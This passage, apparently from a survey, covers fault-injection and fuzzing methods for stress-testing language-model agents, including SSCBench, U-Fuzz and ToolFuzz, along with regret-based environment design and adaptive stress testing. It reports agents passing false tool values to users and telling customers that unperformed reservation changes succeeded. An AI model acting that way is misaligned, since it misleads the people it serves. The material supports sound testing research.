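The same five configurations passed only 47.5% of the scenarios with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population, and the program replaced the figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion, though the altered response still gave the year. Three agents presented the census figure as current, and the other two noticed the date and supplied a newer figure.

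Automatic retries, the usual remedy for faults that produce an error, do little for stale data. On the weakest agent, which used a Llama model, retries raised the pass rate for timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10, while the rate for stale data stayed at 3 or 4 in 10 under every remedy that Mazumder and Lia tried. A retry helps when the second response is better than the first, but a stale response doesn't trigger a retry. These scenarios are limited evidence for general rates, since Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality ones themselves and describe their findings as a hypothesis.

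*Tools Fail* (2024) observed that researchers had hardly studied how models recover from unreliable tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents pass on well-formed but wrong values. They gave 14 models web search for factual questions, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code for arithmetic. In each tool response, they changed only the content that mattered for the answer. For a question about Germany's chancellor, for example, the altered search results named the former chancellor Olaf Scholz.

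The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the wrong content reached the final answer, counting only runs in which the agent received it. A high rate doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake, because tools are meant to supply what the model doesn't know. Yang and colleagues therefore also calculated an override rate, which is the adoption rate on items the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

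| Tool | Adoption rate, plausible errors | Override rate, plausible errors |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries from a second model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents adopted implausible errors less often, but still did so in 12.6% of runs where the search results made an unrelated substitution, such as giving the chancellor's name as "11". On a smaller set of questions, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted plausible wrong search results about half the time, with override rates between 33.3% and 40.0%.

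Some of this trust is reasonable, because a model's information about who holds an office may be out of date and a search is the normal way to correct it. The trust is less reasonable for facts that can't change. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after receiving altered search results.

The arithmetic results are also hard to excuse. GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the problems without the tool, but adopted the wrong output on 60.2% of the problems it could solve. The program altered every number that the code printed, so an agent that suspected a fault could have confirmed it by printing the number 1.

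Six of the models adopted the same wrong results in only 1.8% of runs when the results were part of the user's message, compared with 40.2% when they came from the code tool. The two setups also differed in whether the models had access to tools, so where the results appeared may not explain the whole gap.

Only 4.2% of the final answers that contained a wrong search or code result included a warning. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong code result, they mentioned a conflict in their written reasoning 88% to 96% of the time and the correct value 64% to 73% of the time. Instructing models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption of wrong results from 40.2% to 30.4% for code and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools worked.

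### Whether the agent saw the evidence in time

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for concluding that an agent ignored the evidence against a false value it passed on. A test must establish that the evidence actually contradicts the injected statement and that the agent received it before first using the false information. The second condition can fail because the agent chooses its own tool calls and may look too late or never.

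The benchmark attaches a fault contract to each fault. The contract specifies the record and the moment that the fault concerns, the false statement that the agent receives, the source that can refute it, and why that source is sufficient. Evidence counts only if it satisfies five conditions:

- Its source is at least as authoritative as the altered response.
- It concerns the same record.
- It concerns the same state of that record, or the same request.
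- The alteration did not affect its source.
- It contradicts the false statement without information that only the tester has.

He and colleagues also required each case to have at least one recorded sequence of permitted tool calls that would give the agent the evidence before it needed the affected information. They admitted 120 cases, 30 for each of four fault operators, from the retail and airline parts of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers.

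| Operator | What the agent receives | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | A return flight dated too early | The outbound flight in the same response, since a round trip can't end before it starts |
| PaySource | The wrong category of payment method | The payment identifier in the same response, once the agent knows what it means |
| ItemOption | The wrong option for an ordered item, such as a different variant | The shop's product record, once the agent has matched it to the item |
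| WriteEffect | "Success" for a reservation change that never happened | A fresh look at the reservation |

WriteEffect shows why it matters when an agent sees evidence of a fault, even when runs contain the same fault and the same false claim. Suppose the agent requests a flight change at step 5, receives a false success, and later tells the customer that the flight has changed. If it rereads the reservation at step 6 and tells the customer at step 7, it sees the evidence before making the claim. If it tells the customer at step 6 and rereads at step 7, it sees the evidence too late. In a third run, it tells the customer without ever rereading the reservation, so it doesn't see the evidence at all.

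He and colleagues ran five agent configurations, built on two DeepSeek models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They introduced faults only in tasks the agent had already solved without them. The fault took effect in 1,189 of the 1,191 faulted runs. Three configurations repeated each case three times, so the main analysis uses one run per case and configuration.

| Operator | Runs with known timing | Evidence before first use | Evidence after first use | Evidence never seen | Runs that adopted the fault |
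|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | 149 | 149 | 0 | 0 | 149 of 149 |
| PaySource | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 89 of 150 |
| ItemOption | 91 | 40 | 49 | 2 | 47 of 58, without control cases |
| WriteEffect | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 | 101 of 141 |

The agent adopted the fault in 101 WriteEffect runs. It saw contrary evidence before first use in only 17 of them and after first use in 27. In the other 57, it never saw any.

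The agent can be said to have ignored the evidence in 17 of the 101 runs in which it adopted the fault. The fairest rate is 17 of the 57 runs in which the evidence arrived in time, or 30%, compared with an overall adoption rate of 72% for the same fault. The agent adopted the fault in all 84 runs without timely evidence, and its shortcoming there was that it didn't check before speaking. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on the stakes, because rereading a record after every successful write adds a call each time. For a flight change or a refund, one extra call is a small burden.

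The results also differ by model. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never reread it in 30 runs and adopted the fault every time. Ranking the models by adoption would put V4 Pro far below Luna without measuring how V4 Pro responds to evidence, because it never received any. By subtraction, the other DeepSeek model, deepseek-flash, accounts for 13 or 14 of the 17 runs in which a model had the evidence and still made the false claim.

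Developers need to know which failure occurred, because an agent that overlooks evidence needs better reasoning about what it has read, while one that never looks may only need a prompt to look. He and colleagues tested this by removing a cue to reread the reservation. Runs that reread it fell from 61 to 18 of 115, and adoption rose from 76 to all 115. The comparison shows that the cue matters, though the researchers caution that it doesn't isolate the arrival of evidence as the cause.

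ReturnDate is the benchmark's best support for the stronger accusation, because all 149 runs adopted the false date even though the same response contradicted it. But noticing the conflict requires comparing two dates that nobody asked the agents to compare, so they may have missed it.

Late evidence changed what agents said afterwards. In WriteEffect, 26 of the 27 runs that saw the evidence only after making the false claim no longer endorsed the claim at the end, while 14 of the 17 that had the evidence beforehand still endorsed it. A test that scores only the final message would count most of the runs with late evidence as recoveries, although the customer had already received wrong information.

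The same distinction limits what the search results of Yang and colleagues can show. The main contrary evidence there was the model's own knowledge, which doesn't count as evidence under a fault contract. Their rates measure how often false values reach users, but don't establish that the agents had read a reliable source that contradicted those values.

### Fuzzing persistent memory

Many agents store facts from earlier conversations and retrieve them later. Retrieved facts reach the model much as tool responses do, and an agent can use them wrongly even when every stored record is correct. Meng, Tang and colleagues built a fuzzer called U-Fuzz to find such cases (*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, 2026).

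A seed consists of a question and a snapshot of the agent's memory. For each seed, the fuzzer separately stores the expected answer and the records that support it. It then changes either the question or the memory, but not both. The table shows the fuzzer's six mutations applied to a refund agent whose memory says that a customer named Ana wants refunds as store credit.

| Mutation | Example | Expected result |
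|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question | "How should we refund Ana?" becomes "What is Ana's refund method?" | Store credit |
| Ask about something else in memory | The question becomes "How should we refund Ben?" | Ben's method |
| Ask about something not in memory | The question becomes "What is Ana's locker code?" | The agent says it doesn't know |
| Update the record | Ana asks for refunds to her card from now on | Card |
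| Delete the record | The tester removes Ana's preference | The agent says it doesn't know |
| Change an unrelated record | The tester adds Ben's delivery address | Store credit |

U-Fuzz validates every mutant before running it. A rephrased question must still ask for the same fact about the same person and period, and an updated value must appear in memory as the current one. The validator never uses the agent's answer. If it accepted an update only when the agent remembered the new value, it would discard the cases in which the agent forgot it.

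The fuzzer then runs the parent and the mutant on separate copies of the memory, because asking a question can itself write to memory. It checks whether the two results have the relation that the mutation should produce. A rephrased question should yield the same supporting records and answer, while an update should replace them.

U-Fuzz selects mutants by the novelty of what they retrieve, not by these failure verdicts. It keeps a mutant for the next round if the mutant retrieved a record that no earlier run in the round had retrieved, or retrieved records in a new order. To decide which mutants get the remaining runs, it averages three measures of novelty: the share of retrieved records that are new, whether their order is new, and how much their ranking differs from the parent's. Suppose a rephrased question retrieves five records, two of them new, for a score of 0.4. The order is also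 new, which scores 1, and the ranking differs from the parent's by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mutant's priority is (0.4 + 1 + 0.3) / 3, or about 0.57.

Meng and colleagues gave every method 8,000 valid runs on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, with four memory systems. The table shows the average number of distinct failures over three trials.

| Method | Mem0 | A-Mem | Graphiti | MemOS |
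|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 12.7 | 21.7 | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| Language model writes and picks mutants | 22.0 | 29.7 | 27.3 | 26.0 |
| Language model predicts which mutants will fail | 23.3 | 35.7 | 23.3 | 25.3 |
| Guidance by newly reached records only | 27.7 | 31.3 | 30.3 | 30.0 |
| U-Fuzz, question changes only | 33.0 | 57.0 | 39.7 | 41.3 |
| U-Fuzz, memory changes only | 27.0 | 48.3 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
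| U-Fuzz, both | 45.3 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 53.7 |

U-Fuzz found more than three times as many failures as random mutation on every system, and it also led on a second benchmark with half the budget. On Graphiti, which stores memories as a graph of linked facts, U-Fuzz found twice as many failures as a search guided by newly reached records. The two searches retrieved nearly the same share of the stored records (46% for U-Fuzz and 47% for the other), so reaching more records doesn't explain U-Fuzz's lead. Graphiti was also the only system on which memory changes exposed more failures than question changes.

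The U-Fuzz failures in this table include cases where the old record ranks above the new one after an update, even if the model then reads both and answers correctly. Some memory systems keep old records on purpose as history. Meng and colleagues also ran a test that hid the retrieved records, so that only the final answer could reveal a failure, which is a better guide to what a user would notice. With 2,000 runs on Mem0 and Graphiti, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, U-Fuzz still found more failures than random mutation or an unguided language model.

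### Faults in a tool's documentation

An agent can also receive wrong data from a tool that works as designed if the documentation doesn't explain how to call it. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) searches for such documentation gaps by varying the user's request without changing the tool's responses.

Their clearest example is a tool for searching PubMed, a database of medical papers. A user asked for papers from 2020 on cancer and RNA technology. The agent put "2020" among the search words, and the tool returned a paper from 2024. To the agent, this was a silent fault, although nobody had altered the response. The tool's documentation had left out PubMed's special syntax for dates. When the researchers added it, the agent wrote a correct query and got a paper from 2020.

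ToolFuzz looks for tool crashes and wrong answers. To find crashes, it combines conventional fuzzing with a language model that writes natural requests. To find wrong answers, it writes several versions of a request with the same meaning, for example by replacing "libraries" with "public libraries" and "San Francisco" with "SF". If the tool's documentation is good, all versions should lead to the same tool call and the same output. ToolFuzz reports an error only if the calls differ, the outputs differ, and the agent's answers also disagree with a language model's majority-vote answer.

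Milev and colleagues tested ToolFuzz on 32 public tools from LangChain, a framework for building agents, and on tools they wrote themselves. They compared it with two simpler methods that asked GPT-4o to write difficult requests. ToolFuzz found 41 distinct crash errors with 3,297 requests, or one for every 80. The simpler methods found 38 and 42, but needed 759 and 487 requests per error. The researchers also checked every report of a wrong answer by hand. They confirmed 622 of ToolFuzz's 1,156 reports, a false discovery rate of 46%, compared with 11 of 124 and 15 of 178 for the simpler methods. The 622 confirmed requests probably include many that expose the same problem, since the 999 requests that crashed a tool exposed only 41 distinct errors.

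The researchers then gave a language model the failing requests and asked it to rewrite the documentation. With the rewritten documentation for a file-management toolkit, an agent using GPT-4o mini completed 33.4% of tasks, up from 22.2%. The agent completed 30.1% when the rewrite was done without the failing requests, or 31.9% when the language model could also read the tool's code, so most of the gain came from better documentation in general. The failing requests helped more with a plain command-line tool whose original documentation was poorer. The agent's completion rate there rose from 21.5% to 30.4%, compared with 25.4% for the best rewrite without them.

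## Choosing environments that are hard but solvable

The simplest search objective is to minimise the agent's score. A search that uses only this objective drifts toward configurations in which no agent could succeed, because no task gives a lower score than an impossible one.

Suppose, for example, that the refund agent is now less consistent and fetches the later pages in one run out of five. A customer wants a refund on the oldest order, and the score is the share of runs in which the agent refunds the right order. The table compares the agent with a reference solver, which is a second agent, a planner or a stored solution that shows what is achievable.

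| Configuration | Reference solver | Refund agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: 5 orders, pages of 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Long list: 20 orders, pages of 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Long list, with the next-page call removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A search for low scores would return the last configuration, but a developer would learn nothing about the agent from it because the tool never returns the oldest order.

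Regret is the average total reward that the best possible agent would get in a configuration minus the average total reward that the tested agent gets there. It is written as regret = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ), where U is the average total reward, θ is the configuration, π is the tested agent and π* is the best possible agent for that configuration. Regret is zero in an easy configuration where the tested agent already does as well as possible, and in an impossible one where no agent could do better.

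A configuration is solvable if some sequence of actions available to the agent leads to the required outcome, so solvability depends on what the tester counts as success. If passing the case to staff counts as correct when the order is unreachable, the configuration without the next-page call becomes solvable. A reference solver that passes the case to staff scores 1.0, so an agent that refunds the wrong order has a regret of 1.0. The reference solver also needs the same tools and information as the agent. A solver that could query the shop's database directly would find the oldest order, and the agent would appear to have a regret of 1.0 on a task it could not complete.

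Dennis, Jaques and colleagues observed the drift toward impossible tasks in an experiment with a simulated hopping robot (*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, 2020). An adversary applied extra forces to the robot's joints and earned a reward for lowering the robot's score. The cap on the adversary's strength rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's during the first 300 rounds. Once the cap reached 100%, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. An adversary that maximised regret kept the task solvable without a carefully tuned cap.

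The two objectives can also favour different agents. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, agent A scores 0 in each of two environments, while agent B scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. A's worst score is one point higher than B's. But A's largest regret is 100 and B's is 1, so B is the better choice for keeping the largest regret small.

### The three players in PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues used regret to generate training environments. In unsupervised environment design, a developer supplies an environment with adjustable parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses settings that suit the learner's current ability. Their algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three players together: a learner, a reference solver and a generator that builds environments. Each round has five steps:

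1. The generator chooses the environment's parameters.
2. The learner and the reference solver each attempt the environment several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the reference solver's best result minus the learner's average result.
4. The generator and the reference solver receive this regret as their reward, and the learner receives its negative.
5. All three players update their policies.

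If the reference solver scores 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 in four attempts and the learner scores 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, the estimated regret is the solver's best score minus the learner's average, 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7. Dennis and colleagues found that using the best attempt made the generator's reward less noisy. But this method overstates regret when results depend on luck. If a tool fails in half of all runs whatever the agent does, the reference solver succeeds at least once in four attempts about 94% of the time, while the learner averages 0.5, so the estimate averages 0.44. The true regret is zero, because no agent could succeed more than half the time.

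PAIRED produces a curriculum because regret is largest on easy tasks that the learner still fails. In the mazes, an agent that reaches the goal gets a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps used / step limit). With a limit of 250 steps, a reference solver gets 0.91 in a maze that takes 25 steps and 0.28 in one that takes 200. If the learner fails both, the generator gets a higher reward for the short maze. Once the learner can solve short mazes, the generator has to build harder ones.

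### The equilibrium argument and its assumptions

Dennis and colleagues proved that if training settles in the right way, the learner has the smallest possible worst-case regret. The proof relies on a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. It has four steps:

1. Treat the generator and the reference solver as one player, who chooses an environment together with a way of solving it.
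2. That player's reward is the regret and the learner's reward is its negative, so one side gains exactly what the other loses.
3. By the minimax theorem, the learner's strategy at equilibrium minimises the most that the other side could win.
4. The most the other side could win is the learner's largest regret in any environment.

A small worst-case regret can guarantee that a policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Suppose success always earns between 75 and 100, failure earns between −1 and 0, and some policy succeeds in every solvable environment. That policy's regret never exceeds 25. A policy that fails in even one solvable environment has a regret of at least 75 there, so it can't have the smallest worst-case regret.

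The argument needs several assumptions that may not hold in practice.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Training reaches an equilibrium | Players that learn at the same time may never settle |
| The generator and the reference solver jointly choose the best environment and solution | They learn separately, so the generator may build environments that the reference solver hasn't learned to solve |
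| The possible environments and actions are finite in number | With continuous settings, an equilibrium may not exist without further conditions |
| The adjustable parameters cover the conditions of real use | The guarantee doesn't extend to conditions that the generator can't build |

Dennis and colleagues also proved a weaker result that doesn't need the generator and the reference solver to coordinate. The learner could always copy the reference solver, so its regret at equilibrium is never above zero. If its regret were above zero in some other environment, the generator would switch to that one. The learner therefore does at least as well as the reference solver in every environment, but this is a weak guarantee if the reference solver performs poorly.

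### Maze results

The mazes had a 15-by-15 grid, and the agent saw only a 5-by-5 area of it. The generator placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 walls. Dennis and colleagues then tested the learners on mazes designed by people. Five separately trained learners made 10 attempts each. The table shows two of the harder mazes.

| Training environments | Solved "Labyrinth" | Solved "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
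| Random placement of walls | 0% | 0% |
| Generator that minimises the learner's score | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

These percentages come from only 50 attempts each, and every method did well on the simplest test environments. PAIRED was also sensitive to how the generator placed objects. When the generator instead went through the grid square by square and chose what to put in each, learners solved only mazes with a shortest path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the original design. The researchers suspect that an untrained generator of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes. These have zero regret, so the generator gets no signal to improve from.

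### A weak or favoured reference solver

The accuracy of PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how capable its reference solver is. If the reference solver for the refund agent also stopped at the first page, the long list would have an estimated regret of zero, and the search would miss a real failure.

The reference solver can also have an advantage over the agent that is irrelevant to the test. It shares a reward with the generator, so both gain when the generator builds environments that happen to suit the reference solver. This amounts to collusion, even if the two never communicate. Suppose the refund agent's reference solver had learned the format of one courier's tracking codes and the agent had not. A search for high regret would produce many parcels from that courier, and the developer would learn little about how the agent handles long order lists.

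*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) documented this effect in a car-racing simulator, under the name "over-exploitation" of the reference solver's strengths. As training went on, PAIRED's generator settled on simpler tracks that happened to favour the reference solver, and the learner ended up driving badly even on simple tracks.

Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) applied PAIRED to websites in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*. Their generator assembled sites from 40 components, such as text boxes, menus and product carousels. The agents, which were small neural networks rather than language models, had to log in, enter addresses or book flights. The original PAIRED failed to learn, partly because the learner and the reference solver scored about the same early in training, so regret was close to zero and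 gave the generator little feedback.

Gur and colleagues made two changes. First, their version has two agents with no fixed roles, and whichever does better on a site is the reference solver. Regret is the better result minus the average of the two. If one agent scores 0.6 and the other 0.2, regret is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. This estimate is never negative, but it is still zero when both agents fail on a solvable site. Second, they added a budget rule that gives the generator more reward for leaving out components while the better agent scores poorly, and more for adding them once that agent scores well.

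With both changes, agents completed more than 80% of tasks at the easiest of four difficulty levels, on test sites absent from training. They also beat agents trained on random sites or on a fixed schedule of increasing difficulty. Neither flexible roles nor a fixed reference solver is reliably better, though. Flexible roles helped on websites, but Dennis and colleagues had earlier found that they gave worse results than a fixed reference solver in mazes. They pointed out that the generator cannot coordinate with a reference solver that keeps changing.

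### Replaying and editing difficult environments

Jiang and colleagues studied Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which draws configurations at random, scores the learner's run in each one and stores those with the highest scores. In each round, it either draws a new configuration or replays a stored one. It needs neither a trained generator nor a reference solver. The store resembles a fuzzer's pool of seeds, except that the learner also trains on its contents.

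Jiang and colleagues' robust PLR uses new random configurations only for scoring and trains the learner only on replayed ones. They derived this change from a bound on regret. If a share 1 − p of training uses random configurations and the rest uses those with the highest regret, the learner's worst-case regret at equilibrium is at most 2B(1 − p) above the smallest possible value, where B is the range of possible results. When results range from 0 to 1, the bound is 1.0 if half the training is random, which guarantees nothing because it covers the full range, and zero if the learner trains only on replays.

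Without a reference solver, the program has to estimate regret from the learner's own record. One estimate that Jiang and colleagues used is the learner's highest result so far in a configuration minus the result its value function (a learned estimate of future reward) predicts. For the refund agent's long list, the highest result might be 1.0 and the prediction 0.2, giving the correct regret of 0.8. But if the agent had never fetched a second page, its highest result would be 0 and the estimate would be zero, the same as for the impossible configuration.

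The replay methods still did better than PAIRED. In mazes, PLR and robust PLR took fewer than 250 million training steps to beat the results Dennis and colleagues had reported for PAIRED after 3 billion. On 20 racetracks modelled on Formula One circuits, robust PLR beat ordinary PLR with half as many training updates. Adding a store to PAIRED made it less likely to produce overly simple tracks, but the learner still did worse than one trained on random tracks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret may depend on only a few parameters, which would make good configurations easy to find at random. They expect random sampling to work less well in larger and more complex settings.

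Other methods edit configurations. ACCEL (2022) starts with simple environments, such as empty rooms, and makes small random changes, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the goal. It uses estimated regret to decide which results to replay. This is close to mutation fuzzing, with regret as the fitness function.

### When the score isn't regret

Replay and editing methods depend on estimates of regret, which can be poor. *No Regrets* (2024) tested this in JaxNav, a simulated navigation environment, by including a method that calculated regret nearly exactly. This method drew only solvable configurations and scored each as 1 minus the learner's success rate. The best possible success rate on a solvable configuration is 1, so the score is close to the true regret.

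This method did well, which suggests that poor estimates of regret had been holding the other methods back. The only method that matched it selected configurations for their learnability, meaning how much the learner could still gain from practising on them. The advantage was in the hardest configurations, and average success over all configurations was about the same for every method.

The same score did badly when the program could also draw unsolvable configurations. In the refund example, the failure rate is 0 for the short list, 0.8 for the long list and 1.0 when the next-page call is missing, so the search would again choose the unsolvable configuration. A tester who uses the failure rate in place of regret needs to remove unsolvable configurations first.

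### Regret that training can't reduce

Regret can mislead the search even when it is computed exactly. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe a T-shaped maze with a goal hidden in one of its two arms. Reaching the goal earns 1 and entering the wrong arm earns −1. An agent that knew where the goal was would earn 1, but the learner can only guess and earns 0 on average, so regret stays at 1.0 however long training lasts. Ordinary mazes in their example have a regret of at most 0.9. A generator that maximises regret therefore keeps producing T-mazes, and the learner gets almost no practice on ordinary mazes that it could still learn to solve.

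A game with 64 levers demonstrates this. The one correct lever earns 1 and any other earns −1. In some configurations the agent can see which lever is correct, and in others the answer is hidden and the rewards are 10 times as large. Guessing a hidden answer earns about −9.7 on average instead of 10, a regret of 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret can't exceed 2. Robust PLR trained the agent almost entirely on configurations with hidden answers, and the agent then failed when the answer was visible, although it only had to pull the lever it was shown.

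Beukman and colleagues propose ReMiDi, a method that trains in stages, starting with the configurations that have the highest regret. It then fixes the learner's behaviour in any situation those configurations could produce, and trains on other configurations that the learner can tell apart from them. In the lever game, ReMiDi learners always pulled the correct lever when they could see it, and did no worse than robust PLR when they couldn't. The method requires knowing in advance which situations each configuration can produce, which may be impractical outside simple simulations.

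Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to have regret that training can't reduce. They acknowledge that stalled learning had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because existing estimates of regret were too inexact to single out configurations with this kind of regret. They expect stalled learning to matter more as the estimates improve.

Language-model agents can also have high regret because a tool leaves out information they need. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, for example, a search tool returned only the first of two matching reservations. A reference solver with access to the full database would ask the customer which one to cancel, so an agent that acted without asking would have high regret each time. More training on that tool wouldn't help. The developer would have to change what the tool returns.

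### PACE and the position in 2026

*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) scores each configuration by how much training on it changes the learner's parameters, rather than by regret. Like PLR, it draws random configurations and replays the highest-scoring ones. After a run, the program makes a trial update, measures the change and discards the update. The score is the squared size of the change divided by the step size.

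The justification is a short calculation. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change in the parameters improves the result fastest. If the learner takes one step of size α along the gradient g, its parameters change by αg, and the expected improvement is approximately α|g|², which equals |αg|²/α. For a fixed step size, the improvement is therefore approximately proportional to the squared size of the parameter change. Yuan and colleagues describe the calculation as a motivation, because it assumes a single small step along the exact gradient and real training works differently.

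In principle, the score could also reward noise. When an agent guesses in a T-maze, a win pushes its parameters one way and a loss pushes them the other. These changes cancel out over many runs, but the squared size of each is positive, so the maze could keep getting a high score even when the agent has nothing left to learn there.

Yuan and colleagues compared five methods on 12 mazes and on Craftax, a much more complex game with several floors, enemies and long-term goals. They trained 10 learners per environment with each method.

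| Method | Mazes solved, on average | Average reward in Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Random configurations | 59.9% | 27.7 |
| PLR | 70.1% | 25.4 |
| Robust PLR | 65.0% | 23.8 |
| ACCEL | 65.0% | 22.7 |
| PACE | 82.8% | 31.2 |

PACE did best overall and had the highest reward on 17 of the 20 Craftax test levels. But the researchers chose the methods' settings using the same 12 mazes, and apparently the same 20 Craftax levels, that they tested on, so the results probably overstate performance in new environments. A separate test on 51-by-51 mazes is more convincing. PACE solved 72.3% of them, more than any of the other four methods. The paper's text and results table also give different summary scores for Craftax, with 0.694 for PACE in one and 0.750 in the other.

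Among the other methods tested on Craftax, all three that used estimated regret did worse than random configurations, which is a reason for caution about relying on it. The comparison doesn't include PAIRED, which Yuan and colleagues left for later work because it needs extra agents and more computation.

### Generating training environments and testing a finished agent

These methods aim to improve a learner, while a tester wants to find failures in an agent that no longer changes. Regret is useful for both purposes, but the equilibrium guarantee doesn't apply to testing because it describes the policy a learner reaches after training against the generator. With a fixed agent, a search for high regret looks for the solvable configurations where the agent performs furthest below the best achievable result.

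The best configurations for training may be the wrong ones for a tester. Suppose a reference solver always succeeds in three configurations, while the refund agent succeeds in none of its runs in the first, half in the second and all in the third. Regret is then 1.0, 0.5 and 0. The second may be the most useful for training, because an agent that never succeeds may get little signal to learn from. A tester would want to see the first one at the top of the list, because it is the most serious failure. Most companies that build on a commercial language model also can't compute PACE's score, because they can't see the model's parameters.

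Regret tends to favour easy tasks, which is useful in testing. If the score includes a small bonus for using fewer tool calls, a 20-order list that the reference solver finishes in two calls has higher regret than a 100-order list that takes ten, provided the agent fails on both. The developer then gets the simpler example to debug. Language-model agents vary between runs, so the tester should compare average results for both the agent and the reference solver. PAIRED's best-of-several estimate would report failures whenever a tool broke down at random.

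The store of replayed configurations is also useful for testing. For a fixed agent, it is a list of known failures, and rerunning them only makes the scores more precise. After changing the model or prompt, the developer can rerun the whole list to see which failures remain, but has to recalculate every regret because the old scores apply only to the old agent.

Tests of language-model agents often use a simpler check than regret. SSCBench and AgentPerturb, for example, confirmed only that an agent could do what each test required. Such checks rule out impossible tasks but don't measure how far the agent falls short.

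Regret also doesn't depend on how often a configuration occurs. If a customer had 10,000 orders, listed 10 to a page, the refund task would be solvable with enough tool calls, and the agent would have high regret on it even if no shop had ever had such a customer.

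## Deciding whether a condition could occur in real use

Plausibility is how likely a configuration is to arise in real use without a tester arranging it. If a failure occurs only when a customer has 10,000 orders, and no shop has such a customer, a developer can ignore it. Plausibility is different from severity, which is how much harm a failure does, and from solvability, which is whether any agent could complete the task in that configuration. An outage of the payment service that lasts all afternoon is plausible, but no agent could complete a refund during it.

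The refund agent that always stops at the first page fails with three combinations of page size and order count. The number of orders it leaves unread is a simple measure of how severe each failure is.

| Failing combination | Orders unread | Share of requests | Orders unread per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 orders, pages of 10 | 10 | 1.8% | 180 |
| 100 orders, pages of 10 | 90 | 0.2% | 180 |
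| 100 orders, pages of 50 | 50 | 0.3% | 150 |

Consider an agent that reads only the first page of a customer's orders, where each page holds 10. A search for the most severe failure returns a customer with 100 orders, 90 of which the agent misses. A search for the most likely failure returns a customer with 20 orders, a case that is nine times as common but has only 10 missing orders. If the score is pass or fail, regret (the reference solver's score minus the agent's) can't rank these cases, because the solver always succeeds and the agent always fails. Multiplying severity by frequency gives a tie, so the developer has to decide whether nine customers with 10 missing orders each are worse than one customer with 90.

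### Adaptive stress testing step by step

Designers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems met this problem early, because a simulated pilot can nearly always cause a collision by swerving at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe a method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that looks for the most likely path to a failure. It works as follows:

1. The tester builds a simulator containing the system under test and its environment, with a probability model for the disturbances. A disturbance is anything random in the environment, such as the wind or another pilot's manoeuvres.
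2. At each time step, a search program chooses a disturbance.
3. The simulator advances one step. It returns the probability of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance, which measures how close the run has come to a failure.
4. The program calculates a reward. Each ordinary step earns the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. A run that ends in failure earns a fixed amount, often zero, and a run that ends without one loses its miss distance.
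5. The program uses the total reward to choose disturbances in later runs, and keeps the best run it has found.

The search is then a reinforcement-learning problem in which the disturbances are the searcher's actions. The reward uses the logarithm of each disturbance's probability because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most likely one.

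Suppose a refund conversation has two random steps. The order tool responds normally with probability 0.89, times out with probability 0.10, or returns an out-of-date record with probability 0.01. The customer then repeats the request with probability 0.20 or writes nothing more. The last two columns show the total reward when the penalty for a run without a failure is 3 points and when it is 100.

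| Run | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Total, penalty of 3 | Total, penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout, repeated request; the agent refunds twice | 0.020 | −3.91 | −3.91 | −3.91 |
| Out-of-date record, no further message; the agent refunds an order that already had a refund | 0.008 | −4.83 | −4.83 | −4.83 |
| Normal response, no further message; no failure | 0.712 | −0.34 | −3.34 | −100.34 |

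An ordinary conversation in which nothing goes wrong ranks first with the small penalty, while the double refund ranks first with the large one. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) therefore recommend a large fixed penalty, to which the tester can add a measure of distance from failure. They used a penalty of 10,000 for a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, and an infinite penalty for aircraft.

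They also point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit for every other failure. This limit applies to each failure separately, so several together can exceed it. In the refund example the limit is 1.8%, but the three failing combinations together account for 2.3% of requests. The limit also holds only if the search found the most likely failure. Koren and colleagues warn that the search can settle on a less likely one and that it needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario.

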